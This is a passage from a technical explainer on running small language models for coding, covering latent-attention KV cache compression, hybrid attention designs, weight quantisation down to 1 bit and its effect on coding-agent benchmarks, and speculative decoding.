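Here h is the layer's input for one token, a vector of 7,168 numbers in DeepSeek-V3, and the Ws are weights learned in training. The first step compresses h into a latent vector c of 512 numbers. The next two expand c into the keys and values of all 128 heads, which would take 32,768 numbers to store. The last step makes an extra key p of 64 numbers that encodes the token's position. The cache holds only c and p, or 576 numbers per token in each layer.

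Expanding c for every earlier token, each time the model writes a new one, would waste much of the saving. Liu and colleagues set out how DeepSeek's software avoids this. Multiplying the query by the expanded key gives the same result as shrinking the query and multiplying it by c:

q·(W₂c) = (W₂ᵀq)·c

With 10,000 tokens in the context, each head therefore transforms one query instead of rebuilding 10,000 keys. For the values, the head takes the weighted sum of the compressed vectors and expands that sum once.

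Most models record word order by rotating each query and key by an angle that depends on the token's position in the text, a method called rotary position embedding, or RoPE. Rotating the expanded keys would break the shortcut, because a different rotation for each token would come between the query and W₂. DeepSeek therefore handles position separately, rotating only the short key p, which all heads share. A token's score is the sum of a content match, from c, and a position match, from p.

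How much memory MLA saves depends on the comparison. According to *Predictive Multi-Tier Memory Management for KV Cache in Large-Scale GPU Inference* (2026), DeepSeek-V3 stores 1,152 bytes per token in each layer, 57 times less than ordinary attention would need. But Llama-3-70B, which uses grouped-query attention, the design developers would otherwise choose, stores 4,096 bytes, only about 3.6 times as much as DeepSeek-V3.

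### Does MLA change the quality of the output?

Raschka reports that in DeepSeek's V2 paper, grouped-query attention did worse than ordinary attention and MLA did slightly better. The MLA result is odd because MLA stores less information than ordinary attention. Wang and Kantarcioglu (2025), in *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques*, suspect that the gain came from the separate position key rather than the compression, but they know of no test of the position key on its own.

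Liu and colleagues also found that MLA did better when they trained models of 2.9 billion parameters. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was 13.73 with MLA and 14.14 with grouped-query attention. The MLA model scored 58.75% on common-sense questions and the grouped-query model 57.89%, but neither result is strong evidence about programming ability.

In *GLM-5* (2026), researchers at the Chinese company Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University compared MLA with grouped-query attention on HumanEval, a coding test of 164 short Python exercises. MLA scored lower than the grouped-query model, which had eight sets of keys and values.

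| Attention design | Numbers stored per token and layer | Reading (RACE) | Mixed reasoning (BBH) | School maths (GSM8K) | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grouped-query | 2,048 | 79.6 | 53.3 | 47.6 | 38.5 |
| MLA | 576 | 77.8 | 48.9 | 46.2 | 33.5 |
| MLA, adjusted training | 576 | 79.9 | 51.8 | 45.0 | 36.7 |
| MLA, adjusted training, fewer and wider heads | 576 | 79.6 | 51.3 | 47.5 | 36.6 |

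The researchers traced the problem to Muon, the algorithm that updated the weights during training. Muon treated the expansion matrices for all heads as one block. When the researchers split each matrix by head, so that the heads could change at different rates, most of the gap closed. DeepSeek trained V3 with a different algorithm, AdamW, which may explain why DeepSeek did not report the same problem.

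On HumanEval, MLA trailed by five points, or about eight exercises, before the adjustment and by about three exercises after it, a gap that could easily be chance. The scores also come from models that had not yet had the later training that turns them into coding agents, and none of the three comparisons included a repository benchmark. Trained carefully, MLA appears to do about as well as grouped-query attention while using roughly a quarter of the cache.

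### The cache of Qwen3.8-27B

Qwen's 27B model does not use MLA, but its model card gives enough detail to work out what MLA would add. Only 16 of its 64 layers have normal attention with a full cache. Each of these has 24 query heads and four sets of keys and values, with 256 numbers per key or value. Each of these layers therefore stores 2 × 4 × 256 = 2,048 numbers per token, or 4 KiB at 16 bits per number. (A KiB is 1,024 bytes, and a GiB is about 7% more than a GB.) Together, the 16 layers store 64 KiB per token, or 16 GiB for the full window of 262,144 tokens.

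The other 48 layers use Gated DeltaNet, a form of linear attention. Each keeps a table that takes up a fixed amount of memory, instead of a list that grows with each token. For each new token, the layer partly replaces what the table holds under the token's key with the token's value. Gates control how much the layer overwrites and how much of the old content fades.

The table below compares this design with four alternatives for a model of the same shape. The MLA rows use DeepSeek's cache size of 576 numbers per token per layer (512 + 64). This is realistic for a small model, since *GQLA* (2026) gives the same two settings for the 30B GLM-4.7-Flash. The last column assumes 7 GB of free memory, which is what a 4-bit copy of the previous Qwen 27B model leaves on a 24 GB card. Other software takes some of that, so the real figures would be lower.

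| Design | Cache per token | Cache for 262,144 tokens | Tokens that fit in 7 GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary attention in all 64 layers | 1,536 KiB | 384 GiB | 4,000 |
| Grouped-query in all 64 layers | 256 KiB | 64 GiB | 27,000 |
| MLA in all 64 layers | 72 KiB | 18 GiB | 95,000 |
| Qwen's design: grouped-query in 16, DeltaNet in 48 | 64 KiB | 16 GiB | 107,000 |
| MLA in 16, DeltaNet in 48 | 18 KiB | 4.5 GiB | The full window |

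Qwen's design already saves slightly more memory than using MLA in every layer would. Epoch AI's memory budget for small models also looks too cautious, because Epoch expected the cache to take 15 GiB at 20,000 tokens and Qwen3.8-27B needs about 1.2 GiB.

A smaller cache can help a model solve more tasks when its context limit is too short for them. Going from the second row to the third would raise that limit from 27,000 tokens to 95,000, and coding sessions often run past 27,000. In tests by Fan and colleagues, enlarging the window from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens more than doubled the 30B Nemotron-3's score without context management, but added only four points with it. A smaller cache would therefore matter much more in a harness without context management than in one with it.

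Going from the fourth row to the fifth would probably help much less. When the harness managed its context, Nemotron-3 did no better with a 128,000-token window than with a 64,000-token one, and Qwen's design already allows about 107,000 tokens. Larger repositories and very long tasks might still need a larger window.

MLA would also make long sessions somewhat faster. With 100,000 tokens in the context, Qwen3.8-27B has to read about 6.6 GB of cache for each new token, on top of 13.5 GB of weights at 4 bits. On a machine that reads 614 GB per second, reading the cache lowers the maximum speed from 45 tokens per second to about 31. MLA in the 16 attention layers would shrink the cache to 1.8 GB and raise the maximum to about 40.

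Real speed also depends on arithmetic, and MLA requires more of it during generation. According to *GLM-5*, each MLA head compares 576 numbers per earlier token, against 128 in the grouped-query design. The last row of the HumanEval table is from an attempt to reduce this arithmetic by using a third fewer heads.

MLA's speed also depends on the number of graphics cards. In the speed tests in *GQLA*, with 128 sessions of 8,192 tokens running at once, MLA was faster than grouped-query attention on one NVIDIA H800 server card, but grouped-query attention was 1.79 times as fast as MLA with the work split across eight. Liu and colleagues explain that cards can divide up separate heads, but MLA has a single compressed vector per token, so every card has to load the whole cache. Their proposed version, with four smaller vectors, generated text 2.8 times as fast as MLA when they split the work across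 cards. People who run a small model on one card don't have this problem.

### What the small models of 2026 use instead

Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery* records the attention design of dozens of open-weight models. None of the 2026 models it lists with 20 to 40 billion parameters uses MLA. Among the small models discussed so far, only GLM-4.7-Flash uses it. The table shows how many layers keep a cache for the whole context in some of the others.

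| Model | Layers with a full cache | Other layers that handle context |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 16 | 48 Gated DeltaNet |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 10 | 30 Gated DeltaNet |
| NVIDIA's 30B hybrid of August 2026 | 6 | 23 Mamba-2 |
| Muse Glimmer-30B | 13 | 39 sliding-window |
| North Mini Code (30B) | 13 | 36 sliding-window |
| Gemma 4 31B | 10 | 50 sliding-window |
| Inkling 2 Mini | 4 | 20 sliding-window |
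| Granite 4.1 30B (IBM) | 64 | None |

Mamba-2 layers, like DeltaNet layers, keep a state of fixed size. NVIDIA's model therefore needs only 6 KiB of additional memory per token, or 1.5 GiB for 262,144 tokens, a third of what Qwen3.8-27B would need with MLA in its 16 attention layers.

A sliding-window layer uses normal attention but looks back only a fixed distance, so it can discard older keys and values. That distance is 1,024 tokens in Inkling 2 Mini. Raschka lists the model's cache at 192 KiB per token, counting all 48 runs of its looped layers. Only eight of those runs look back over the whole context. If every run stores the same amount per token, the cache grows by about 32 KiB per token after the first 1,024.

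MLA would save little memory in some of these models. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B caches 20 KiB per token. With DeepSeek's 576 numbers per layer, Qwen's ten attention layers would take 11 KiB. MLA would save far more in Granite 4.1, which caches 256 KiB per token.

### What the alternatives cost

MLA keeps a separate entry for every token, so the model can look up an exact variable name from 80,000 tokens back. A DeltaNet or Mamba-2 layer merges all the tokens into one state and cannot retrieve them individually. Raschka (2026), in *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs*, says Qwen keeps one normal attention layer in every four because retrieval from a merged state is less precise.

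The GLM-5 researchers measured the loss by converting half the layers of a 9B model from full attention to designs that need less compute and training each version on another 190 billion tokens. RepoQA tests whether a model can find a particular function in a long stretch of code.

| Version of the 9B model | RepoQA at 64,000 tokens | RepoQA at 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Full attention in every layer | 69.0 | 65.8 |
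| Sliding window in every other layer | 50.3 | 39.3 |
| Sliding window in layers picked by a search | 62.3 | 51.2 |
| Gated DeltaNet in half the layers | 65.5 | 56.2 |
| Simplified DeltaNet in half the layers | 65.5 | 58.5 |

All the more efficient designs lost accuracy, and the loss grew with context length. Even the best one lost seven points at 128,000 tokens. However, the simplified DeltaNet version beat the original at that length on a test of learning from examples in the prompt, by 81.8 to 77.4.

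These figures may overstate how much the more efficient attention layers hurt the models in the table of small models. The 9B model had learned to use full attention everywhere and had to adapt, whereas a model trained with those layers from the start can learn to work around their limits. Raschka reports that sliding windows had minimal effect on quality in Google's own tests of Gemma 3. Coding agents can also make up for weak retrieval by searching the files again, although this takes extra steps.

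If the loss is real, MLA in every layer might be the better choice for a 27B model that does long coding tasks. It would take 18 GiB at the full window, against 16 GiB for Qwen's design, and every layer could look up any token. But it would process long prompts more slowly, because the compute for full attention grows with the square of the prompt's length, while a DeltaNet layer's grows linearly.

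Another technique, DeepSeek Sparse Attention, reduces that work by using a small extra component to pick out the earlier tokens worth comparing. The GLM-5 researchers added it to GLM-4.7-Flash and trained the result on 150 billion tokens. On RULER, a test of finding and combining items in long text, the new version was within 0.35 points of the original at 128,000 tokens and slightly ahead at 16,000 to 64,000. This is good evidence that a 30B model can have a compact cache and attention that takes less computation without losing accuracy on long inputs, but weaker evidence about coding, since RULER does not involve writing programs. GLM-4.7-Flash already had MLA when Zhou and colleagues found it far behind the larger GLM-4.7 on long tasks.

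### Large models compress the cache too

MLA is more common in large open-weight models than in small ones. Sarvam uses grouped-query attention in its 30B model and MLA in its 105B model. Mistral switched to MLA when its Small line grew from 24B to 119B parameters. Raschka's gallery also lists MLA in Tencent's 770B Hy4, Mistral's trillion-parameter model and GLM-5.4 (about 750B).

Moonshot's Kimi K3 combines MLA with linear attention. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, about 100 times as many as Qwen3.8-27B, but it stores only 27 KiB per token, compared with Qwen's 64 KiB. The attention designs of the Claude and GPT models are not public, but nothing prevents their developers from using the same methods.

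## How far can weights be compressed before coding suffers?

The weights of a small model usually take more memory than its KV cache. Qwen3.8-27B needs 16 GiB of cache for its full context window, while its weights, published at 16 bits each, take about 55 GB. Quantisation shrinks the weights by storing each one in fewer bits. In tests with coding agents, this model loses little or no performance at 4 to 5 bits per weight. At 3 bits the result depends on the compression method. At 2 bits the best published version solves a quarter fewer long coding tasks, and at 1 bit the model is useless for this work.

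### Rounding a weight to 4 bits

A simple 4-bit format stores each weight as one of 16 integers, from −8 to 7, and uses a shared scale to convert the integers back into approximate weights.

To store the weights 0.31, −0.12, 0.04 and −0.70 in 4 bits, the software divides the largest absolute value, 0.70, by 7 to get a scale of 0.1. It then divides each weight by the scale and stores the result, rounded to the nearest integer. To use the weights later, it multiplies the integers by the scale. A symmetrical 2-bit format has only the integers −1, 0 and 1, so the scale becomes 0.70.

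| Original weight | 4-bit integer | Converted back | Error | 2-bit integer | Converted back | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.31 | 3 | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 0.31 |
| −0.12 | −1 | −0.10 | 0.02 | 0 | 0 | 0.12 |
| 0.04 | 0 | 0 | 0.04 | 0 | 0 | 0.04 |
| −0.70 | −7 | −0.70 | 0 | −1 | −0.70 | 0 |

At 4 bits, only the smallest weight disappears. At 2 bits, only the largest survives.

One unusually large weight can make the others that share its scale less accurate. If a weight of 2.80 joined the four above, the scale would rise to 0.4, and 0.31 would come back as 0.40. Formats therefore divide the weights into small blocks, each with its own scale. *GLM-5.2 NVFP4*, a post by the model-hosting company Umans, describes NVIDIA's 4-bit format, NVFP4. Every 16 weights share an 8-bit scale, which adds half a bit per weight, so each weight takes about 4.5 bits in total.

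### How to limit the damage

Most people who run models at home use files that someone quantised after training. The quantising software runs sample text, called calibration data, through the model to find which weights matter most. desigeek (2026) describes two common methods. AWQ protects the weights that prove most sensitive on the sample text, and GPTQ searches each layer for the 4-bit values that best reproduce the original.

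The choice of sample text matters for coding. Many methods calibrate on short passages from the web, but a coding agent works through long sessions full of tool output. *NariQ* (Kim, 2026) instead calibrates on recorded coding sessions and counts only errors in the tokens the model itself wrote. It also applies a random rotation to the weights to reduce the harm from outliers, and gives more bits to the parts of the model where rounding does the most damage. Specialising too far can weaken other skills, though. An early 2-bit version tuned on coding sessions alone scored 77.3% on competition mathematics, against 97.7% for the original. Adding general text raised that to 86.0%.

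A developer can also use quantisation-aware training, which rounds the weights during training so that the model learns weights that still work well when rounded. Google released versions of its Gemma 3 models trained this way for 4-bit weights. Unsloth, a company that publishes compressed copies of open models, measured the 27B version at 70.6% on a general-knowledge test, against 71.5% at full precision.

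Umans argues that such training determines whether compression hurts coding. It let volunteers use a third party's 4-bit version of the 744B GLM-5.2, quantized after training, for four days. They loved the speed at first, but several went back to the 8-bit version because the 4-bit one made more mistakes. Kimi K2.7-Code, which Moonshot trained for 4 bits, lost no quality when NVIDIA converted it to NVFP4.

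This is weak evidence. The volunteers knew which version they were using, and Umans had told them beforehand that it doubted the quality. The Kimi comparison is between two 4-bit versions, so it can't show what Kimi lost in going down to 4 bits.

Mixed schemes use different numbers of bits per weight for different parts of a model. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* describes a copy of DeepSeek V4 Flash that fits on a 128 GB laptop. This copy keeps attention, the shared experts and the output layer at 8 bits and compresses the other experts, which hold most of the weights, to about 2 bits.

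Dense models can use the same idea. HivenetQuant's *Qwen3.8-27B-NVFP4* uses 4 bits per weight in the feed-forward blocks and 8 in the most sensitive attention and DeltaNet layers. It is doubtful that those layers need the extra bits, because *mnma Qwen3.8-27B NVFP4 (Minima)* puts all 496 of the model's main weight matrices at 4 bits and reports scores within noise of the original on its own tests.

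### Weights with three values

BitNet, a design from Microsoft Research, goes much further and allows each weight only the values −1, 0 and 1. Each weight then needs log₂ 3, or about 1.58, bits, so 27 billion of them would take about 5.3 GB.

The 2-bit columns of the table above use the same three values, and they show why rounding a finished model this way does so much harm. BitNet models instead train with weights restricted to these values from the start. The software keeps a precise copy of every weight and rounds it each time the model processes text, but applies corrections to the precise copy. Many small corrections can therefore add up until the rounded weight flips from 0 to 1. After training, only the rounded weights are kept.

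Microsoft's best-known BitNet model, released in 2025, has 2 billion parameters and was trained on 4 trillion tokens. Its developers reported that it performed about as well as full-precision models of similar size. Its three-valued weights save a lot of memory, but the model is less than a tenth the size of the small models in this comparison, and no model that size is a serious candidate for repository work. None of the leading small coding models uses three-valued weights.

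The "1-bit" files that people download are made differently, by compressing models after training. Unsloth's *Qwen3.8* describes formats that replace each group of eight weights with the closest match from a fixed list of patterns. The longest list, with 2,048 patterns, takes 1.56 bits per weight, and the shortest, with 256, takes 1.19. On one very large model, the compressed version's first choice of next token matched the original's 79% of the time at 1.56 bits and 66% at 1.19.

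### The budget of a 24 GB card

A model's size in gigabytes is roughly its number of parameters in billions times the bits per weight, divided by eight. Willison ran a 16.8 GB copy of Qwen3.6-27B in Q4_K_M, a common 4-bit format that works out to about 5 bits per weight for this model.

The table below uses Qwen3.8-27B, whose cache takes 64 KiB per token. The last column assumes that nothing else uses the card.

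| Bits per weight | Size of the weights | Left on a 24 GB card | Tokens of context, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 55 GB | Does not fit | – |
| 8 | 29 GB | Does not fit | – |
| About 5 (Q4_K_M) | 17 GB | 7 GB | 107,000 |
| 3.0 | 10.1 GB | 13.9 GB | 212,000 |
| 2.5 | 8.4 GB | 15.6 GB | 238,000 |
| 2.0 | 6.8 GB | 17.2 GB | The full window |

The software also needs working memory. Migdał estimates in *Benchmarking Qwen3.8 27B quantizations* that the 17 GB file leaves room for about 64,000 tokens of context on a 24 GB card. Jain ran models on a laptop alongside a browser and an editor, and found that a larger compressed model could seem to fit but leave too little memory for a long coding session.

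Going below 4 bits therefore allows a longer context on a 24 GB card and makes smaller cards usable. The 17 GB file does not fit on a 16 GB card, but a 3-bit version leaves almost 6 GB free, enough for up to 90,000 tokens.

Storing the cache itself at 8 bits would double all these token counts. desigeek tried this with Qwen3.6-27B on 34 programming exercises. Within two attempts per exercise, the model solved 26 with the normal cache, 25 with a plain 8-bit cache and 29 with an 8-bit cache whose scales the software had calibrated beforehand. The differences are too small to rank the three caches.

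### Tests with coding agents

Compressing weights to 8 bits causes no measurable loss in coding performance. *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (2026) tested the same models at different precisions as agents reproducing known security flaws. Qwen3.5-27B succeeded in as many runs at 8 bits as at 16, and in one more at 4 bits. Qwen3.8-27B succeeded in four more runs at 8 bits than at 16.

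Speed accounts for at least two of those four. The 8-bit version generated 41.5 tokens per second and the 16-bit version 23.3. At the slower rate, two of the 8-bit version's successful runs would have hit the time limit. Quantisation can therefore raise a score without improving the model.

Small tests can easily mislead. In desigeek's main comparison, Qwen3.6-27B solved 24 of the 34 exercises at 16 bits, 29 at 8 bits and 30 with 4-bit AWQ, but rounding is very unlikely to have improved the model. In the cache test, what seems to be the same 8-bit setup solved 26, so chance alone can move the result by three. A faulty file or an incompatible setup can do far more harm than rounding. A GPTQ version of the same model loaded normally but answered every prompt with punctuation.

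At 4 bits, most tests also show no clear loss. Migdał ran Qwen3.8-27B on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and found that the 17 GB Q4_K_M file matched the 16-bit original, which matched the score Qwen reports. According to Kim, NVIDIA's 4-bit version stays within 1.6 points of the original on Terminal-Bench and solves at least as many DeepSWE tasks. If that holds for Qwen3.6-27B, compression is probably not the main reason a compressed copy scored so far below Alibaba's results in outside tests.

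*Beyond Accuracy* (Mehboob, Shafique and colleagues, 2026) tested four older models of 7 to 32 billion parameters on 115 competition problems, with a tool for running code. None of the 4-bit versions did significantly worse, but the test was too small to rule out a real loss. The largest drop, from 13.9% to 10.7% for the 32B model, is almost a quarter of what that model could solve. Quantisation also changed how the models worked. The 16-bit 7B model solved 17 problems without running any code and 10 after testing its program. When quantised with AWQ, it solved none without testing and 25 after testing.

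The clearest differences appear below 4 bits. The table shows results for Qwen3.8-27B on the 113 tasks of DeepSWE 1.1 and on Terminal-Bench 2.1. Kim tested the NariQ files in Claude Code. Unsloth produced the other results in a different harness, so each file is comparable only with the 16-bit model in the same harness.

| File | Bits per weight | DeepSWE tasks solved | Terminal-Bench score |
|---|---|---|---|
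| Original, Kim's tests | 16 | 44 | 62.6 |
| NariQ | 3.00 | 47 | 63.8 |
| NariQ | 2.50 | 46 | 60.2 |
| NariQ | 2.00 | 33 | 52.4 |
| Original, Unsloth's tests | 16 | 45.7 | 59.2 |
| Unsloth | 4.16 | 41.0 | 55.7 |
| Unsloth | 3.80 | 42.5 | 56.7 |
| GSQ-RCO | 3.00 | 29.0 | 51.2 |
| Unsloth | 2.50 | 24.5 | 44.6 |
| Unsloth | 2.27 | 14.5 | 41.0 |

Two models compressed to exactly 3 bits per weight can differ widely in how well they code. The GSQ-RCO version solved 63% as many DeepSWE tasks as the original, while the NariQ version had no measurable loss.

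NariQ's result still needs confirmation because Kim both developed the method and tested it, using one model and a single attempt per DeepSWE task. To keep the test fair, Kim removed every project that appears in DeepSWE from the calibration data. The files need a modified version of llama.cpp, which so far runs well only on NVIDIA's newest cards.

Migdał found that at 1 bit, the 27B model answered multiple-choice science questions about as well as random guessing, and that longer thinking made it worse. Unsloth warns against using its own 1-bit versions of this model as agents, because they loop, return empty answers or fail to call tools.

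### Why long tasks show more damage

The 3-bit GSQ-RCO file appears to lose little on short problems, scoring 96.9% on competition mathematics against 97.7% for the original. But a DeepSWE task takes an average of about 150 tool calls and 50 minutes, so a small extra risk at each step adds up. If rounding added a one-in-a-thousand chance of a fatal mistake to each tool call, the chance of at least one such mistake would be about 1% over 10 calls and 14% over 150.

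*Mix-Quant* (2026) explains why rounding errors matter more when a model writes than when it reads. When the model reads a prompt, the text is fixed, so a rounding error does not change the words that follow. When it writes, each new token depends on the earlier ones, so one mistake can lead to others throughout the rest of the session.

However, the risk per step does not seem to grow as the session gets longer. In *Flat Score, Amplified Failures*, Jang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested models as customer-service agents and logged every tool call. At 4 bits, Gemma 4 31B called tools it did not have about twice as often as at 16 bits, and that ratio stayed between 1.3 and 2.0 throughout conversations.

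This damage barely lowered Gemma's final benchmark score, which fell from 66.7% to 65.4% even though calls to missing tools rose from 19.5% to 38.3% of all its calls. The benchmark allows ten failed calls per conversation, and the model usually recovered. If only two failures had been allowed, the 4-bit version would have scored 16.7 points lower than the original.

Nearly all the extra mistakes were of kinds that the 16-bit model already made. Jang and colleagues suggest that rounding adds a little noise to the model's scores for possible next tokens, which changes its choice only when two tokens are almost tied. If so, rounding should do little harm to a model whose choices between tools are rarely close. Qwen3.6-27B called missing tools less than 0.5% of the time at either precision.

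Coding agents usually get an error message and another try, so some of this damage will not show in their scores either, but it still slows them down. On tasks that both versions solved, Migdał's 2-bit Qwen3.8-27B wrote about a quarter more tokens than the original.

### Heavily trained models lose more

Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, fitted formulas to more than 465 training runs to predict what quantisation costs. For a model that someone quantises after training, the extra loss follows this form:

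extra loss = C × (Dᵃ / Nᵇ) × e^(−P/γ)

D is the number of training tokens, N the number of parameters and P the number of bits per weight. C, a, b and γ are constants fitted to the data. The damage from quantisation shrinks quickly with each added bit and grows with the amount of training text per parameter. Longer training probably packs more information into each weight, so rounding destroys more of it. The formula predicts that, past a certain point, training on more text makes the quantised model worse.

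This puts small models at a disadvantage, because a 27B model trained on the same text as a 2.4-trillion-parameter model has seen 89 times as much text per parameter. Very small models do seem to lose accuracy easily when compressed. In *BPDQ* (2026), compressing a 0.6B Qwen model with AWQ lowered its school-maths score from 41.0% at 16 bits to 36.2% at 4.3 bits and 9.6% at 3.6 bits.

But Kumar and colleagues worked with models of at most 1.7 billion parameters, and their formula predicts loss on text rather than success at coding. NariQ's results at 2.5 bits suggest that better methods can avoid much of the damage even in a modern 27B model, which was probably trained on trillions of tokens.

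### A larger model at fewer bits

At full precision, Qwen3.8-27B trails the frontier by about 30 points on DeepSWE, and quantisation cannot raise its ability above that level. Quantisation can narrow the gap only by fitting a larger model into the same memory. The 17 GB that hold 27 billion weights at 5 bits each could hold 45 billion at 3 bits or 54 billion at 2.5 bits.

Compressing weights to fit a larger model in the same memory helps as long as the extra parameters improve coding more than the rounding harms it. With NariQ, going from 5 bits to 2.5 would double the number of parameters that fit, with no measurable loss. Going from 2.5 bits to 2 fits only 25% more, and Qwen3.8-27B lost 13 of the 46 tasks it had solved. With ordinary files, compression stops helping earlier, somewhere between 3 and 4 bits.

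Doubling the parameters might not raise coding scores much. In the training studies and harness tests described earlier, each doubling added about one to nine points on SWE-bench Verified. If a doubling added about as much on DeepSWE, even nine points would leave most of the gap there.

For models trained at low precision, theory favours fewer bits more strongly. Kumar and colleagues find that such a model behaves as if it had fewer parameters:

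effective N = N × (1 − e^(−P/γ))

If γ is 3, a 27B model at 4 bits acts like a 20B model, while a 54B model at 2 bits, which also takes 13.5 GB, acts like a 26B model. The 2-bit model has the larger effective size for any value of γ. If BitNet's approach worked at this scale, a model with about 86 billion three-valued weights could fit in 17 GB, but someone would have to train it from scratch.

The best results for low-bit compression come from much larger models. Unsloth reports that a 1-bit version of the 125B Qwen3.8-Flash-Next scores 54.0% on DeepSWE 1.1, while Qwen3.8-27B at 16 bits scores about 40% in its tests. If the larger model shrinks in the same proportion as Unsloth's smallest 1-bit file of the 27B model, it takes about 29 GB, the same as the 27B model at 8 bits. In that much memory, the larger model would score clearly higher despite using far fewer bits per weight.

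A 1-bit version of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash-1017 scores 65.8%, 4 points behind Claude Fable 5, though the test setups differ. If the model has as many parameters as its 284B predecessor, DeepSeek V4 Flash, the file would be about 65 GB. That is too big for one consumer graphics card, but it would fit in a desktop with plenty of RAM. Unsloth ran these tests on its own files, and it also uses prompts from DeepSWE and Terminal-Bench to check how faithful its compression is, so the scores may be somewhat inflated.

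Large MoE models are better suited to 1-bit compression because they have less training text per parameter and most of their weights are in experts that any given token rarely uses. The same compression ruins the 27B model, so extreme compression mostly helps people run larger models at home.

Even extreme compression can't fit the largest models on one 24 GB card. Unsloth's smallest version of Qwen's 2.4-trillion-parameter model takes 397 GB. Fitting it into 24 GB would require an average of 0.08 bits per weight.

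## Can faster decoding and extra attempts make up the difference?

Speculative decoding makes a model write faster without changing what it writes, so it cannot raise pass@1, the share of tasks a model solves in one attempt. A user can spend the time it saves on longer reasoning or more attempts. Extra attempts can help a small model a great deal, but only if some check can pick out a correct one. Programming competitions provide such a check, but repository work often doesn't. Frontier models also gain from extra attempts.

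### Guessing several tokens and checking them together

A model normally has to read all its weights from memory for each token it writes, which is 13.5 GB for Qwen3.8-27B at 4 bits. A single read of the weights is also enough to check five tokens. Speculative decoding uses this by having a small model, the drafter, guess the next few tokens, so that the main model only has to check them.

One round works like this:

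1. The drafter proposes a few tokens, for example four, and records the probability q that it gave each one.
2. The main model processes all four in a single pass and calculates p, the probability it would have given each of them itself.
3. Going from left to right, the software accepts each token with probability min(1, p/q).
4. At the first rejection, the software discards that token and every later guess. It draws a replacement from the leftover distribution, which gives each possible token a probability in proportion to p − q, or zero where q is larger than p.
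5. If the software accepts all four tokens, the main model's pass also supplies a fifth.

vLLM, a project that develops software for running language models, gives an example in which the drafter proposes "sunny", "and", "warm" and "outside". The main model agrees with the first two but prefers "clear" to "warm". The output becomes "sunny and clear", and the software throws "outside" away because it followed a rejected word.

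The acceptance rule makes the output follow the main model's probabilities exactly. Suppose only two tokens, A and B, are possible. The main model gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, while the drafter gives them 0.8 and 0.2, so the drafter proposes A too often.

| Drafter proposes | How often | Chance of acceptance | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75 | A with probability 0.6, and a rejection with probability 0.2 |
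| B | 0.2 | min(1, 0.4 / 0.2) = 1 | B with probability 0.2 |

After a rejection, A has zero probability in the leftover distribution because q is larger than p for A, so the replacement is always B. The output is therefore A with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4, the same as from the main model alone.

The same argument works for any number of tokens. The probability that the drafter proposes a given token and the software accepts it is min(p, q). Rejections followed by a replacement add max(0, p − q), so the total is always p.

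The quality of the drafter therefore affects how long the model takes to answer, but not how good the answers are. Speed can still raise a benchmark score if some runs hit a time limit, as happened when an 8-bit copy of Qwen3.8-27B beat the slower 16-bit original at reproducing security flaws.

### How much time it saves

If the software accepts each guess with the same probability a, and the drafter makes k guesses, the expected number of tokens per pass of the main model is:

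(1 − a^(k+1)) / (1 − a)

This is the sum 1 + a + a² + … + aᵏ. Each pass yields one token, plus a second only if the first guess was right, a third only if the first two were, and so on. In the two-token example, the acceptance rate is 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8. With a = 0.8 and k = 4, a pass yields 3.36 tokens on average.

| Acceptance rate | 2 guesses | 4 guesses | 8 guesses | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
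| 0.5 | 1.75 | 1.94 | 2.00 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 2.44 | 3.36 | 4.33 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 2.71 | 4.10 | 6.13 | 10 |

Actual speed-ups are smaller, partly because drafting takes time. If each guess took 5% as long as a pass of the main model, four guesses would make each round 20% longer and the speed-up would fall from 3.36 to 2.8. Acceptance also tends to fall for later guesses, according to *The economics of speculative decoding*, so the formula gives an upper limit.

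Many recent models come with their own drafter. In multi-token prediction (MTP), the developer trains a small extra part of the model to guess further ahead. This part combines the main model's internal numbers for the text so far with the latest token, so it doesn't need to reprocess the text. Each guess depends on the previous one, so more guesses take more time. Other drafters guess a whole block at once, which is quicker but can produce mismatched words. For example, if "of course" and "no problem" are both likely, the drafter may propose "of problem".

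Measured gains on home machines are useful but modest. In *Qwen's coding model came last. Then I read its answers*, Bartlett (2026) tested a llama.cpp update on an RTX 3090, a 24 GB card. Generation with MTP ran 28 to 42% faster after the update, compared with 55% in an earlier community report. These figures measure the speedup from the update, so the full gain over generating one token at a time may differ. In vLLM's tests on server cards, the benefit varied with the drafter, the number of guesses, the model and the type of text.

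### Why some designs gain less

Checking extra tokens is almost free for a dense model because the weights are already in use. In a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model, extra tokens bring in extra experts, so there are more weights to read. If five tokens in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B each chose their eight experts per layer independently, they would need this many different ones on average:

256 × (1 − (1 − 8/256)⁵) ≈ 38

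By this estimate, a pass over five tokens reads about 2.3 times as many weights as a pass over one. If the pass yields 3.36 tokens, the model runs at most about 1.5 times as fast, while a dense model could run 3.36 times as fast. A wrong guess now also takes extra time. *The economics of speculative decoding* calculates that, for DeepSeek V4 Flash, a machine serving few requests does better without guessing in some cases.

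The penalty mostly disappears on a busy server, which processes many users' tokens together and so uses nearly every expert anyway. That may partly explain why MTP roughly doubled the speed of a much larger MoE model, NVIDIA's Nemotron-3 Ultra with 550 billion total parameters, in *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues, 2026). Each card generated 698.5 tokens per second with MTP and 345.9 without. The model scored 52.9% on competition problems with MTP and 53.5% without. In theory MTP should not change the score, and the difference is small enough to be chance.

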